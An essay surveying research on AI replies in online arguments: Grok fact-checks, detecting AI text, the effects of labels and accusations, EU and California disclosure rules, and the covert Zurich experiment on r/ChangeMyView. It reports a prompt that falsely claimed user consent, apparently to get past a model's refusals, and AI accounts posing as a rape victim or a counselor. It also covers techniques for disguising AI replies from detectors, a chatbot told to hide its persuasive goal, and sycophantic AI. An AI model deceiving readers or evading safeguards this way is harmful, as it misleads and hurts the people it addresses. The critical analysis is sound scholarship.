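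Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, tested how onlookers respond to AI counterspeech. They recruited people who oppose hate speech but mostly stay silent in online discussions, and showed each participant eight hateful posts with replies from a chatbot called Civilbot. The replies varied in tone, in whether they asked a question, and in whether they appealed to reason or emotion.

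Participants generally found the bot credible but thought its reasoning was shallow. Appeals to reason worked better than appeals to emotion, especially in a positive tone. The replies had mixed effects on people's willingness to join in. A good reply could encourage them to speak or make them feel that the bot had already spoken for them, while a bad one could put them off or annoy them enough to write something better. Because the participants already opposed hate speech, the experiment provides little evidence about onlookers who agree with the post.

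Evidence from ordinary users favors a plain, civil style. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyzed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years. Simple opinions without insults were followed by the least hate and toxicity, even when they contained no facts. This is a correlation. The researchers matched similar tweets, but people may still have chosen to be civil in threads that were already calming down.

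### Calling on Grok to settle an argument

An AI reply can also appear because someone in the thread asks for one. On X, any user can tag Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI, and it answers publicly in the thread. An onlooker could write "@grok is this true?" under the rent-control post. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that this question was the most common message to the chatbot in the six months after it joined X.

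*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges between users and Grok from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and politics was the most common topic. Users asked Grok to verify something in 18% of cases, and in another 12.5% they asked it to challenge a view, supply arguments or say who was right. The answers usually reached only a small audience, so silent readers rarely saw them. Grok also has a deliberately humorous persona, which makes it an imperfect example of a calm tone.

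Grok's main advantage is speed. X's other correction system, Community Notes, displays a note under a post when contributors with differing viewpoints agree that the note is helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok answered in a median of 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts ever displayed a note, and those notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

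Fast answers are not necessarily reliable. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers had also rated, Grok's verdicts matched theirs 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. The two bots agreed on about 53% of the posts that both had rated and gave opposite verdicts on about 14%, so each side in a heated thread could sometimes find a bot to support it.

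Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, sampled 50 corrections that users wrote themselves and 50 that involved Grok, on five false claims about subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections had drawn at least one personal attack on the user who posted it, but none of the Grok ones had.

The study's design probably exaggerates the difference of 72% to zero. The Grok group included people who merely asked Grok whether a claim was true, and a question gives an opponent less to attack than a contradiction does. The study also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Grok's own answer could meet that condition, so some of the questions may have drawn no human response. Caramancion counted only attacks on the user, so an insult aimed at Grok would not have counted.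 Tagging Grok may well protect the person who does it, but these figures can't show how much.

### The corrected person and the onlookers

Onlookers seem to learn from these answers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, however, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Participants seem to have been rejecting a particular source more than correction in general.

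Fact-checks may also reduce engagement. *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (LSE USAPP blog, 2025) describes an experiment with invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. The researcher randomly varied whether a fact-check appeared and what kind, and the AI version may have reduced Republicans' engagement the most.

None of the Grok studies described here followed the people whose posts Grok contradicted. The nearest evidence comes from Community Notes, which people write. Public notes make authors 32% more likely to delete the post, according to a University of Rochester report on 264,600 posts. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting improvement in what authors post. The study followed 19,854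 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, and compared them with people whose posts had notes that were never displayed. The estimated change in the number of original posts was −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%).

One group differed from the average. After the note, accounts in the quarter that had previously posted the most misleading content published 10.2% more original posts, and there were weaker signs that they also published more misleading ones. Subgroup results deserve suspicion, but this one remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 characteristics.

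A direct reply may provoke more hostility than a note. Chuai and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment on X in which researchers replied to users who had shared false political news. Afterward, the users' reposts came from lower-quality sources and were more partisan and toxic, although their original posts did not change. One explanation is that a public correction draws a person's attention to the quarrel and away from whether the news is accurate. If that is right, politely correcting the rent-control poster could inform other readers but also lead her to share angrier posts.

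## What happens when readers think or know the writer is an AI

Bär and colleagues suspected that the people they answered on X recognized the tailored replies as machine-written and resisted them for that reason. For this to happen, readers would have to notice or believe that an AI wrote the reply, and that belief would have to make the argument less convincing. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

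### Whether software can spot an AI reply

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine freely available models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics, imitating particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones, using equal numbers of each. It was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform, compared with 50% for guessing.

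Pagan and colleagues next tried to disguise the replies. Giving the model a description of the user made little difference. Showing it ten of the user's earlier replies and some relevant past posts helped more, as did having it write 20 drafts and keeping the one most likely to fool a second program. Even with these changes, the classifier was still right about 70% to 80% of the time.

A software score for toxicity (abusive language) remained one of the most reliable cues, and on X and Reddit it became more important after the disguise. Some differences in emotional language also persisted. Assistant-style models use much less abusive language than people do, so their calm tone is probably part of what the classifier detects. Models without the extra training that turns them into assistants were harder to spot. Pagan and colleagues also counted hedges, but they single out other cues as strongest,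 such as toxicity, word length and emojis.

Eight of the nine models were small, and newer and larger ones may be better at imitating people. But a single sentence gives a classifier very little text to analyze, and the median AI comment in the r/ChangeMyView experiment was much longer, at 226 words.

### Whether readers can

Early studies mostly found that people trying to spot AI-written text do little better than guessing, according to the review *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024). In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) made the task more like reading a thread. They took real Reddit conversations and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write artificial ones of the same length on the same topics. Participants saw a real and an artificial conversation side by side and picked the human one. They were right in 61% of 1,205 judgments overall, 66% when GPT-4o had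 written the artificial conversation and 56% when Llama had. Longer conversations weren't reliably easier to judge.

People can more easily tell AI text from human text when they see the two side by side, as the review also notes. Readers of a real thread don't get such a pair, but they can compare a suspicious comment with dozens of others and check the account's other posts.

Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants what had given the AI away, and analyzed the answers of the 58 people who were right at least 80% of the time. Together, these answers describe a calm, even-handed assistant fairly well. More than four-fifths mentioned style, nearly half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor, about a fifth mentioned formality, and 14% mentioned politeness. Some people noticed that the AI avoided clear positions.

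These 58 people may not have been especially good judges, though. Each of the 203 participants judged about six pairs, and if everyone had the same 61% chance of being right about each pair, roughly 50 participants would have got at least five out of six. The 58 people's answers may therefore reflect what people believe about AI writing more than how it differs from human writing. Those beliefs matter more than the actual differences to a commenter who doesn't want readers to think she is a bot.

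Experience with chatbots seems to make people much better at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read nonfiction articles, half by journalists and half by AI models, and say who had written each. In the first batch, five people who often used chatbots for writing identified about 93% of the articles by GPT-4o and mislabeled only about 3% of the human ones as AI. Their majority vote was wrong on one of all 300 articles. They looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures like vaguely optimistic endings.

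Four people who didn't write with chatbots labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. They still rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5. They treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which caused many of their errors on the human articles.

These groups are very small, and Russell and colleagues found the frequent users by looking for people who resembled their one excellent early participant. They make no claims about social media posts, which are shorter and more informal than magazine articles. One of the five, who relied heavily on signs of informality to identify human writers, caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, a more advanced model, and none after the researchers had the model make its writing sound more human. A few typos or a "lol", like the one an AI account used on r/ChangeMyView, might fool such a reader.

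Length matters too. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, people rated it 7.5 points out of 100 more humanlike. The researchers never asked participants whether they thought their partner was an AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have made them suspicious in later ones. The rating therefore measures how humanlike the AI seemed, not how many people guessed correctly. A 50-word comment would presumably also seem more humanlike, though readers can't see how fast a finished comment was typed.

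*Can AI Change Your View?*, which describes an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, reports that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments from the experiment's accounts. That is impressive over four months and about a thousand posts, but it is weak evidence that nobody suspected anything. A reader who suspects a bot can move on without commenting, and users may hesitate to make an open accusation on a forum that moderators keep civil. Many of the comments also claimed a personal history, which readers don't expect from a machine, so an assistant writing in its default style might have attracted more suspicion.

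### Why most accusations in a thread could be wrong

The studies above gave their judges roughly equal numbers of human and AI texts. In a real thread, AI replies are probably a minority, so even a good judge will mistake many human replies for AI. Suppose the rent-control thread has 50 replies and AI wrote five of them. The table applies the studies' error rates to that thread, treating a classifier with 80% accuracy as equally likely to mislabel a human reply and an AI reply.

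| Judge | AI replies flagged (of 5) | Human replies flagged (of 45) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 80% accuracy | 4.0 | 9.0 | 31% |
| Reader who doesn't write with chatbots | 2.8 | 23.4 | 11% |
| Reader who often writes with chatbots | 4.6 | 1.5 | 76% |

A reader who doesn't write with chatbots would be right about 11% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from picking replies at random. The 76% figure for frequent users is probably too high, since comments are harder to judge than articles.

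Readers will also mistake some human commenters for AI more often than others. If inexperienced readers take a neutral tone as a sign of AI, they will tend to accuse people who write calmly. Someone who wrote "Rent caps stop sudden increases from forcing families out" would be more likely to be accused than someone who wrote "Only an idiot would write this."

### People accused of being bots

People called each other bots long before chatbots could argue well. *You are a Bot!* (2023) traces the accusation on Twitter (now X). Before 2016, "bot" mostly appeared alongside words about automation. Afterward it appeared with insults and political terms, and the accusing tweets became more toxic, while replies in general did not. By then, calling someone a bot had become a way to say that an opponent wasn't a real person with a real opinion, so the accusation is better evidence of the accuser's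 dislike than of how the text was written.

Book reviewers use "AI-generated" in a similar way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found reviewers accusing two books that cannot contain text from a language model. These reviewers seem to have meant that the prose was generic or repetitive. The study treats isolated complaints like these as a weaker signal than several reviewers independently suspecting the same book, which happened with eight books. Independent suspicion is hard to recognize in a thread, because everyone can see the first accusation and later ones may just repeat it.

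Accusers may also be giving fewer reasons over time. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) studied the evidence people cite when they identify writing as AI-generated, and found a widespread belief in a recognizable AI "voice". Editors in one online community gave shorter and shorter explanations for flagging a text, and a growing share of the explanations cited only a community noticeboard and no feature of the text, which left the accused writer nothing specific to answer.

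Formal writers seem to be at particular risk of being mistaken for AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, describe an autistic professor whose emails led to a false accusation and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had made her professor suspicious. Diagnostic manuals list formal, rigid and pedantic language among the traits of autism. To test whether detection software has the same bias, Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After they cut all posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

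The odds of a flag were 25% to 50% higher for the autism forums, though the absolute difference was about four or five posts per thousand. The detector is old, and membership in a forum is a rough guide to who is autistic. Chambers and Kelley couldn't explain the gap well. Detectors tend to flag predictable text, but posts from the two groups were about equally predictable. Earlier work they cite found that detectors more often flag people writing in English as a second language. Neither result shows how human readers judge these writers, though it was people who accused the professor and the student.

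*Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, counted 108 posts by students who said a teacher had wrongly accused them of using AI. These posts drew 4,893 comments, about 45 each. The 33 posts by students who admitted that a teacher had caught them cheating drew about four each. Nobody can check the students' stories, and some may have been guilty, but the attention suggests that many people on Reddit know the experience or fear it.

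### What a label does to an argument

A platform could label a comment as AI-written so that readers don't have to guess. This makes labels useful for research, because experimenters can show everyone the same text and change only what they say about its author.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale.

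About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no detectable difference to how persuasive the message was. The estimated gap between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +2.0. At the low end of that interval, the label would have reduced the message's effect by a little under a fifth. The message was 1.0 point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one, a difference also within the margin of error. The labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

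When the message had no label, 39% of readers thought a person wrote it, 31% thought an AI did, and the rest weren't sure. Readers are probably similarly unsure who wrote unlabeled comments in a thread.

A label might matter more in the rent-control thread than in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, for several reasons. They deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and their label flattered the AI by calling it an expert. Older participants also reacted about 3 points more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

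The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can accept from any source. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI text that sounds personal. Some of the AI comments on r/ChangeMyView did sound personal. Readers who see an AI label on a comment that says "I'm a survivor of abuse" know the story is false, but the label doesn't affect whether a figure for average rents is accurate.

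Labels had no more effect when tested in a live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies. Some participants saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. Others saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

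| What participants saw | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed here because participants didn't need it to know they had talked to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of each group knew, including those who saw no label, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. In a thread, readers often don't know whether the writer is an AI, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their results don't show whether labels are useful in a feed.

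Showing participants the chatbot's instructions cut the shift in half. Those who saw them argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative and colder, but not significantly more annoying or upsetting, and their anger stayed close to the bottom of the scale. The reduction didn't depend on whether they had supported the policy beforehand. The instructions included both a persuasive goal and an order to hide it, so it is unclear which one people reacted to. This matters for threads, where readers already expect replies to try to change their opinions. A similar notice on a thread reply would tell readers little if participants reacted mainly to the goal, but it could considerably weaken the reply's effect if they reacted to the concealment.

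Two other experiments with labels fit this pattern. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices on a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. A notice saying only that the chatbot was an AI did not change users' impressions. Warnings that the chatbot flattered people lowered users' trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on whether they followed its advice.

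In the chatroom experiment by Vuk and colleagues, in which a bot suggested missing arguments, labeling the bot as an AI did not significantly change how many arguments people used. Without the label, people used 0.24 standard deviations more arguments when the researchers presented the bot as a moderator than when they presented it as an ordinary participant. With the label, the gap was 0.08 and no longer significant. People may defer to a moderator less if they know it is a machine, but the experiment wasn't designed to establish this.

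### Disliking the author without rejecting the argument

Readers seem to dislike AI authors, even though AI labels hardly change their opinions on policy. In *Large Language Models Can Argue in Convincing Ways About Politics*, Palmer and Spirling (2023) asked people to judge arguments about American politics written by crowd workers and by a language model. The model's arguments did at least as well as the human ones when the judges didn't know who had written them, but the judges preferred the human arguments when they knew.

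*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, lists several similar results. In one experiment, people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as an AI's than when they were labeled as a human's, especially an expert's. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they thought an AI had written them than when they thought a health agency had. In a third, people thought the adviser was less competent when told that an AI had written the advice, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. A fourth found almost no penalty when the AI tailored its messages to the reader's personality.

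In most of these studies, people rated a message or its author, while Gallegos and colleagues measured what people thought about the policy before and after reading. Ratings and opinions can differ, as they did with uncivil speakers, whom audiences rated as less logical without necessarily moving further from their position. A person who dislikes AI authors can express that dislike when asked which of two arguments is stronger, but she has no reason to think about the author when asked whether colleges should pay athletes. Studies that rely on ratings therefore probably overstate how much a label reduces an argument's persuasiveness, but they measure the damage to the author's reputation quite well.

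Using AI for political outreach may hurt organizations considerably. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them about a political issue they considered very important. Either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot contacted them, aiming either to inform or to persuade. People in both countries found the AI version less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form an opinion. They also expected fewer benefits from it, were more inclined to avoid such campaigns in future and thought worse of the organization behind it. Outreach that openly aimed to persuade drew the same negative reactions when compared with outreach that aimed to inform.

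The participants imagined contact with a campaign and never read an argument, so the study measures how people judge the practice, not how well it works. It is still one of the few experiments on issues people care strongly about. A tenants' union that posted openly labeled AI replies in the rent-control thread might persuade as many readers as before but lose some of their goodwill. Individual commenters have less reputation at stake, and anonymous ones have almost none.

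### When people think they are arguing with a machine

In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, mentioned earlier, people argued back less and were easier to persuade when they thought their partner was an AI. The topics were matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and the partner argued for the opposite of the participant's view.

People who believed they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. A model wrote all the replies under the same instructions, so the difference must have started with what people believed about their partner, though the conversations could then have developed differently.

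In pilot studies, many people said that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was effectively programmed in. Tomaino thinks people enjoy changing someone's mind and so don't bother arguing with an AI they can't persuade.

The researchers tested this explanation by telling participants that the AI could be persuaded. People then argued with it more, and its advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave participants the explicit goal of persuading their partner.

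Both conditions are common in an online argument. The original poster is usually trying to win, or at least to look as if she is winning, and she has an audience to convince even if the bot won't change its position. She may also be angrier about rent control than people are about the best time to exercise. Silent readers can't argue back at all. Tomaino's finding therefore probably applies better to someone who asks a chatbot about rent control in private than to anyone in the thread.

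Evidence on more serious beliefs supports this caution. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment by Boissin and colleagues on people who believed conspiracy theories. Earlier research had shown that talking to an AI could weaken such beliefs, but not whether this was because of the facts it presented or because people may see an AI as less judgmental than a human expert. In the new experiment, the conversations weakened belief whether or not participants recognized that they were talking to an AI. People may defend a conspiracy theory just as hard against an AI as against a human, or the facts may account for most of the effect.

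Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also fits Tomaino's account in one respect. All participants knew equally well that the chatbot was an AI, but those who saw its instructions argued back more and changed their minds less. The researchers measured the arguing after the change of opinion, so they can't say that arguing more made people change their minds less. But if people argue less with a machine because they see no point in it, a reason to be on guard could evidently make arguing seem worthwhile.

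### A label and an accusation

In most threads today, a reader is more likely to be told by another commenter that AI wrote a reply than to see a label saying so. For example, someone writes "ChatGPT wrote this" under the calm reply about rent control. The experiments above tested notices from researchers or survey software, which participants had little reason to doubt. None of them put a label or an accusation into a polarized thread. The closest is the survey experiment on Grok's fact-checks, in which Democrats and Republicans reacted differently once they knew that Grok had written the verdict. But participants in that experiment saw the name of a product with a political reputation, which is more informative than the label "AI".

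The label studies suggest a limit on how much an accusation of AI authorship could change a reply's persuasiveness. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the label raised the share of readers who thought an AI had written the message from 31% to about 95%, but opinions changed by less than 2 points either way. If everyone believed an accusation and learned nothing from it except who the author was, it would probably have a similarly small effect on an evidence-based argument. Any larger effect would have to come from something else the accusation does.

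Platforms use a label to tell readers that an AI wrote the text. A commenter who writes "This is a bot" could also be implying deceit, because the accusation is that someone is pretending to be a person and, often in a political thread, that somebody is paying for it. This is closer to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of hidden instructions, which halved the effect of the conversation, than to their plain label, which did not change it. The comparison is loose, since their participants saw the actual instructions and a thread reader has only a stranger's word.

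Who makes the accusation probably also matters. The rent-control poster and her allies have the strongest motive to say a bot wrote a reply supporting rent caps. Supporters of caps would recognize the tactic, so the accusation may work mostly on readers who already disagreed with the reply and would have been hard to persuade anyway. Readers in the middle can't easily check, and the studies of detection suggest that a calm, neutral tone could make the accusation seem true to them even when it is false.

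An accusation could also stop people from reading. Participants in label experiments have to read the message, or at least get past it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their design can't account for people ignoring the chatbot or leaving early, as they could in a real campaign. If half of those who would have read the reply skip it when they see "bot" underneath, its total influence falls by half, even if it persuades the remaining readers just as well. That loss would be much larger than any that Gallegos and colleagues' label could have caused.

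A person suspected of being an AI can reply with personal details, such as a description of her apartment, though an AI can invent these too. She can also drop the style that made people suspicious by hedging less, being ruder or leaving in her typos. Someone who wants to seem human in a heated thread therefore has a reason to give up the calm tone that keeps her opponents from getting defensive.

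Suspicion of AI may also hurt commenters who write their own replies. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for people who answer posts on mental health forums, calls this "authorship spillover". Participants thought that users who knew such a tool existed would start to doubt every comment, including those that people had written alone. One feared that people seeking help would conclude that nobody had read their posts. These are predictions from people trying out a tool, and the researchers didn't measure trust in a forum before and after. Readers of an argument about rents have less need to feel that someone cares, but the original poster may still want to know whether she could change the mind of the person asking her to reconsider.

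## Disclosure rules and the ethics of posting AI replies

Laws and policies on disclosure mostly apply to automated accounts, companies and organizations. Few cover a private person, such as a tenant who has an assistant write a calm reply about rent caps and posts it under her own name. In most places she does not have to tell readers that an assistant wrote it, so they have to guess.

### The EU's AI Act

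The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the amendments left the transparency date in place, with one limited exception. Under that exception, developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a way that software can detect, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains.

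Three of the duties in Article 50 could affect a thread:

- Developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Developers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text.
- Organizations and professionals must visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

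A tenant who copies a reply from a chatbot into the thread has none of these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a social media bot as an AI that interacts directly with people, but they exclude AI text that another person passes on. They also exempt people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duty to label, even if they share their own deepfakes on social media. The Commission's May draft was stricter. Conventus Law noted that it denied the exemption to someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticize policy decisions, because that affects public discourse. The same reasoning would have made it hard to treat political replies as purely personal.

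The rules differ for paid posters, because anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional. When an employee posts AI replies for a tenants' union, the union has the duty to label them. A public comment that gives facts or opinions about rent caps seems to fit the definition of text that informs the public, though a very short one may not. The union can avoid the label through human review, but a quick read is not enough. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. The union must also publish the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible, which would be difficult for a campaign that posts anonymously.

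Whether disclosure is required also depends on how the text gets into the thread. If the tenant has an AI agent post the reply by itself, its developer must have designed it to say that it is an AI and for whom it is acting. If she copies the same words from a chat window, nobody has to tell the other readers anything.

The *Guidelines* are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. A platform that only carries other people's AI text has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve any marks and labels.

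### California's bot law

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only when the user intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. According to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), the law took effect in July 2019 and defines a bot as "an automated online account". It therefore does not cover a person who pastes AI text into their own account.

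Outside an election campaign, even an automated account could probably argue for rent caps without breaking this law, since it would not be trying to influence a purchase or a vote. Its operator would have more reason to disclose if a rent-control measure were on the ballot. California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025), a bill to amend the law, would have added a duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person. A committee held the bill in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

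### Platforms, forums and AI companies

PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes Reddit's own measures, announced on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an "[App]" label, and Reddit may ask accounts that behave like bots to prove a person is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* explains that users can do this with Face ID or a passkey, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

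Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said users should know "when you're talking to a person and when you're not", according to Social Media Today. But the check is about who operates the account, and a person can operate an account that posts nothing but AI text. The tenant would pass, and the Zurich researchers might have too, since they said a person had reviewed and posted every comment.

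r/ChangeMyView has stricter rules. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes two of them, one that requires users to disclose AI-generated comments and one that prohibits bots. The tenant would therefore have to disclose there, whatever her motives and however carefully she had checked the text. Enforcing the rule is harder, because moderators have to recognize AI text, and both readers and software make many mistakes.

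AI companies also set conditions for their customers. Jaidka and Ahmed summarize the January 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies, which required disclosure when people interact with an automated system and restricted the use of its models for disinformation or false online engagement. The tenant, who posts her own opinion once, seems to be doing neither. Someone who posted as a dozen invented tenants would break the policy.

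The same reply about rent caps can therefore fall under quite different rules.

| Who posts the reply | EU AI Act | California's bot law | r/ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant pastes it under her own name | No duty | No duty | Must disclose |
| An employee pastes it for a tenants' union | The union must label it, unless a qualified person reviews it and the union takes public responsibility | No duty | Must disclose |
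| An AI agent posts it without a person's help | The developer must design the agent to identify itself | The operator must avoid misleading people about the bot to win a sale or a vote | Does not allow bots |

### The Zurich experiment as an ethics case

Covert AI replies also raise ethical questions that these rules don't settle. The experiment on r/ChangeMyView is the best-documented case, partly because the researchers' prompts became public.

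A faculty ethics committee at the University of Zurich had reviewed the project and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said that such advice is not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own work. The researchers went ahead without asking anyone on the forum and later acknowledged breaking its rule on AI comments.

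In one prompt, the researchers asked a model to guess posters' ethnicity, politics and other traits, and falsely told it that these users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers had decided not to seek consent, and may have included this claim to keep the model's safeguards from making it refuse.

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Willison quotes another prompt, which prohibited "deception and lying about facts and real events" but let the model invent a persona with past experiences. People on the forum offer their own lives as evidence, so this permission largely defeats the ban on deception. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes an account that posed as a male rape victim and downplayed the trauma of his assault. Another posed as a domestic violence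 counselor and claimed that the most vulnerable women were those "sheltered by overprotective parents".

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators asked for an apology, asked the team not to publish and complained to the university. According to Retraction Watch, the university's ethics commission replied that it had looked into the matter and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. It also said that it had no power to stop publication, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. In April, after more than a month of exchanges with the researchers, the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment.

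Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving an online community without its consent is low-risk. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university then announced that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish, though the threat of legal action may have influenced them. It also said that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

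Not publishing also has a drawback, because without a full paper and data, outsiders can't resolve the conflicting counts of comments or find out what happened in the threads the researchers dropped.

### The researchers' defense

The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule, but they said the topic was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They described the forum as an ethical setting for the test because its users ask for arguments against their own views. They also said a person had checked every comment for harm and that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

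The point about the setting has some force, because these posters had come to hear the other side. But they had done so on a forum that bans undisclosed AI comments, and they had not offered their posting histories for analysis.

The checks on each comment are less convincing, because they let through the comment from the fake rape victim. A real survivor who read it would have taken it as another survivor's judgment of how much such an assault should hurt. A reviewer looking for dangerous advice or hateful language could easily miss this harm, because it comes from the false identity. The same sentence might be acceptable from a person describing his own life.

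The researchers also claimed to have honored the spirit of the rule on AI, 404 Media reported. A relevant comment that a person has checked may respect the rule if its purpose is to keep out mass-produced junk. But if the rule exists so that members know they are arguing with each other, a covert AI comment defeats that purpose, however good it is. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission, which suggests that they would not have accepted the researchers' reading.

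### The argument against covert replies

The main argument against covert AI replies applies to campaigners and private users as well as to researchers. It has three premises:

1. People who answer a comment assume that a person wrote it.
2. They care whether this is true, and concealment takes away their choice about what to do if it isn't.
3. Covert replies also harm the forum as a whole, and consent from the individuals who receive them can't make up for that.

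If these claims are true, covert AI replies are wrong even when their arguments are good. The claim about harm to the forum doesn't depend on the other two, so the case against covert replies could still hold if either that claim or the other two were false.

### Do readers assume that a person is answering?

Some people think readers should know by now not to trust what they read online. One commenter on Retraction Watch's report said the experiment had broken a trust that was "misplaced to begin with", and another claimed that almost everyone on Reddit was already a bot. Reddit does remove about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity*, many of them before other users see anything they post.

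Readers have more reason to expect replies from people in some places than in others. A third commenter belonged to a small Reddit group devoted to an old video game and knew many of its members well. Members of r/ChangeMyView had a written rule to rely on. A reader of an open thread on X has much less reason to assume that every account is a person, so this premise is weaker there. But a reader who knows that a site contains bots may not know that a particular reply came from one.

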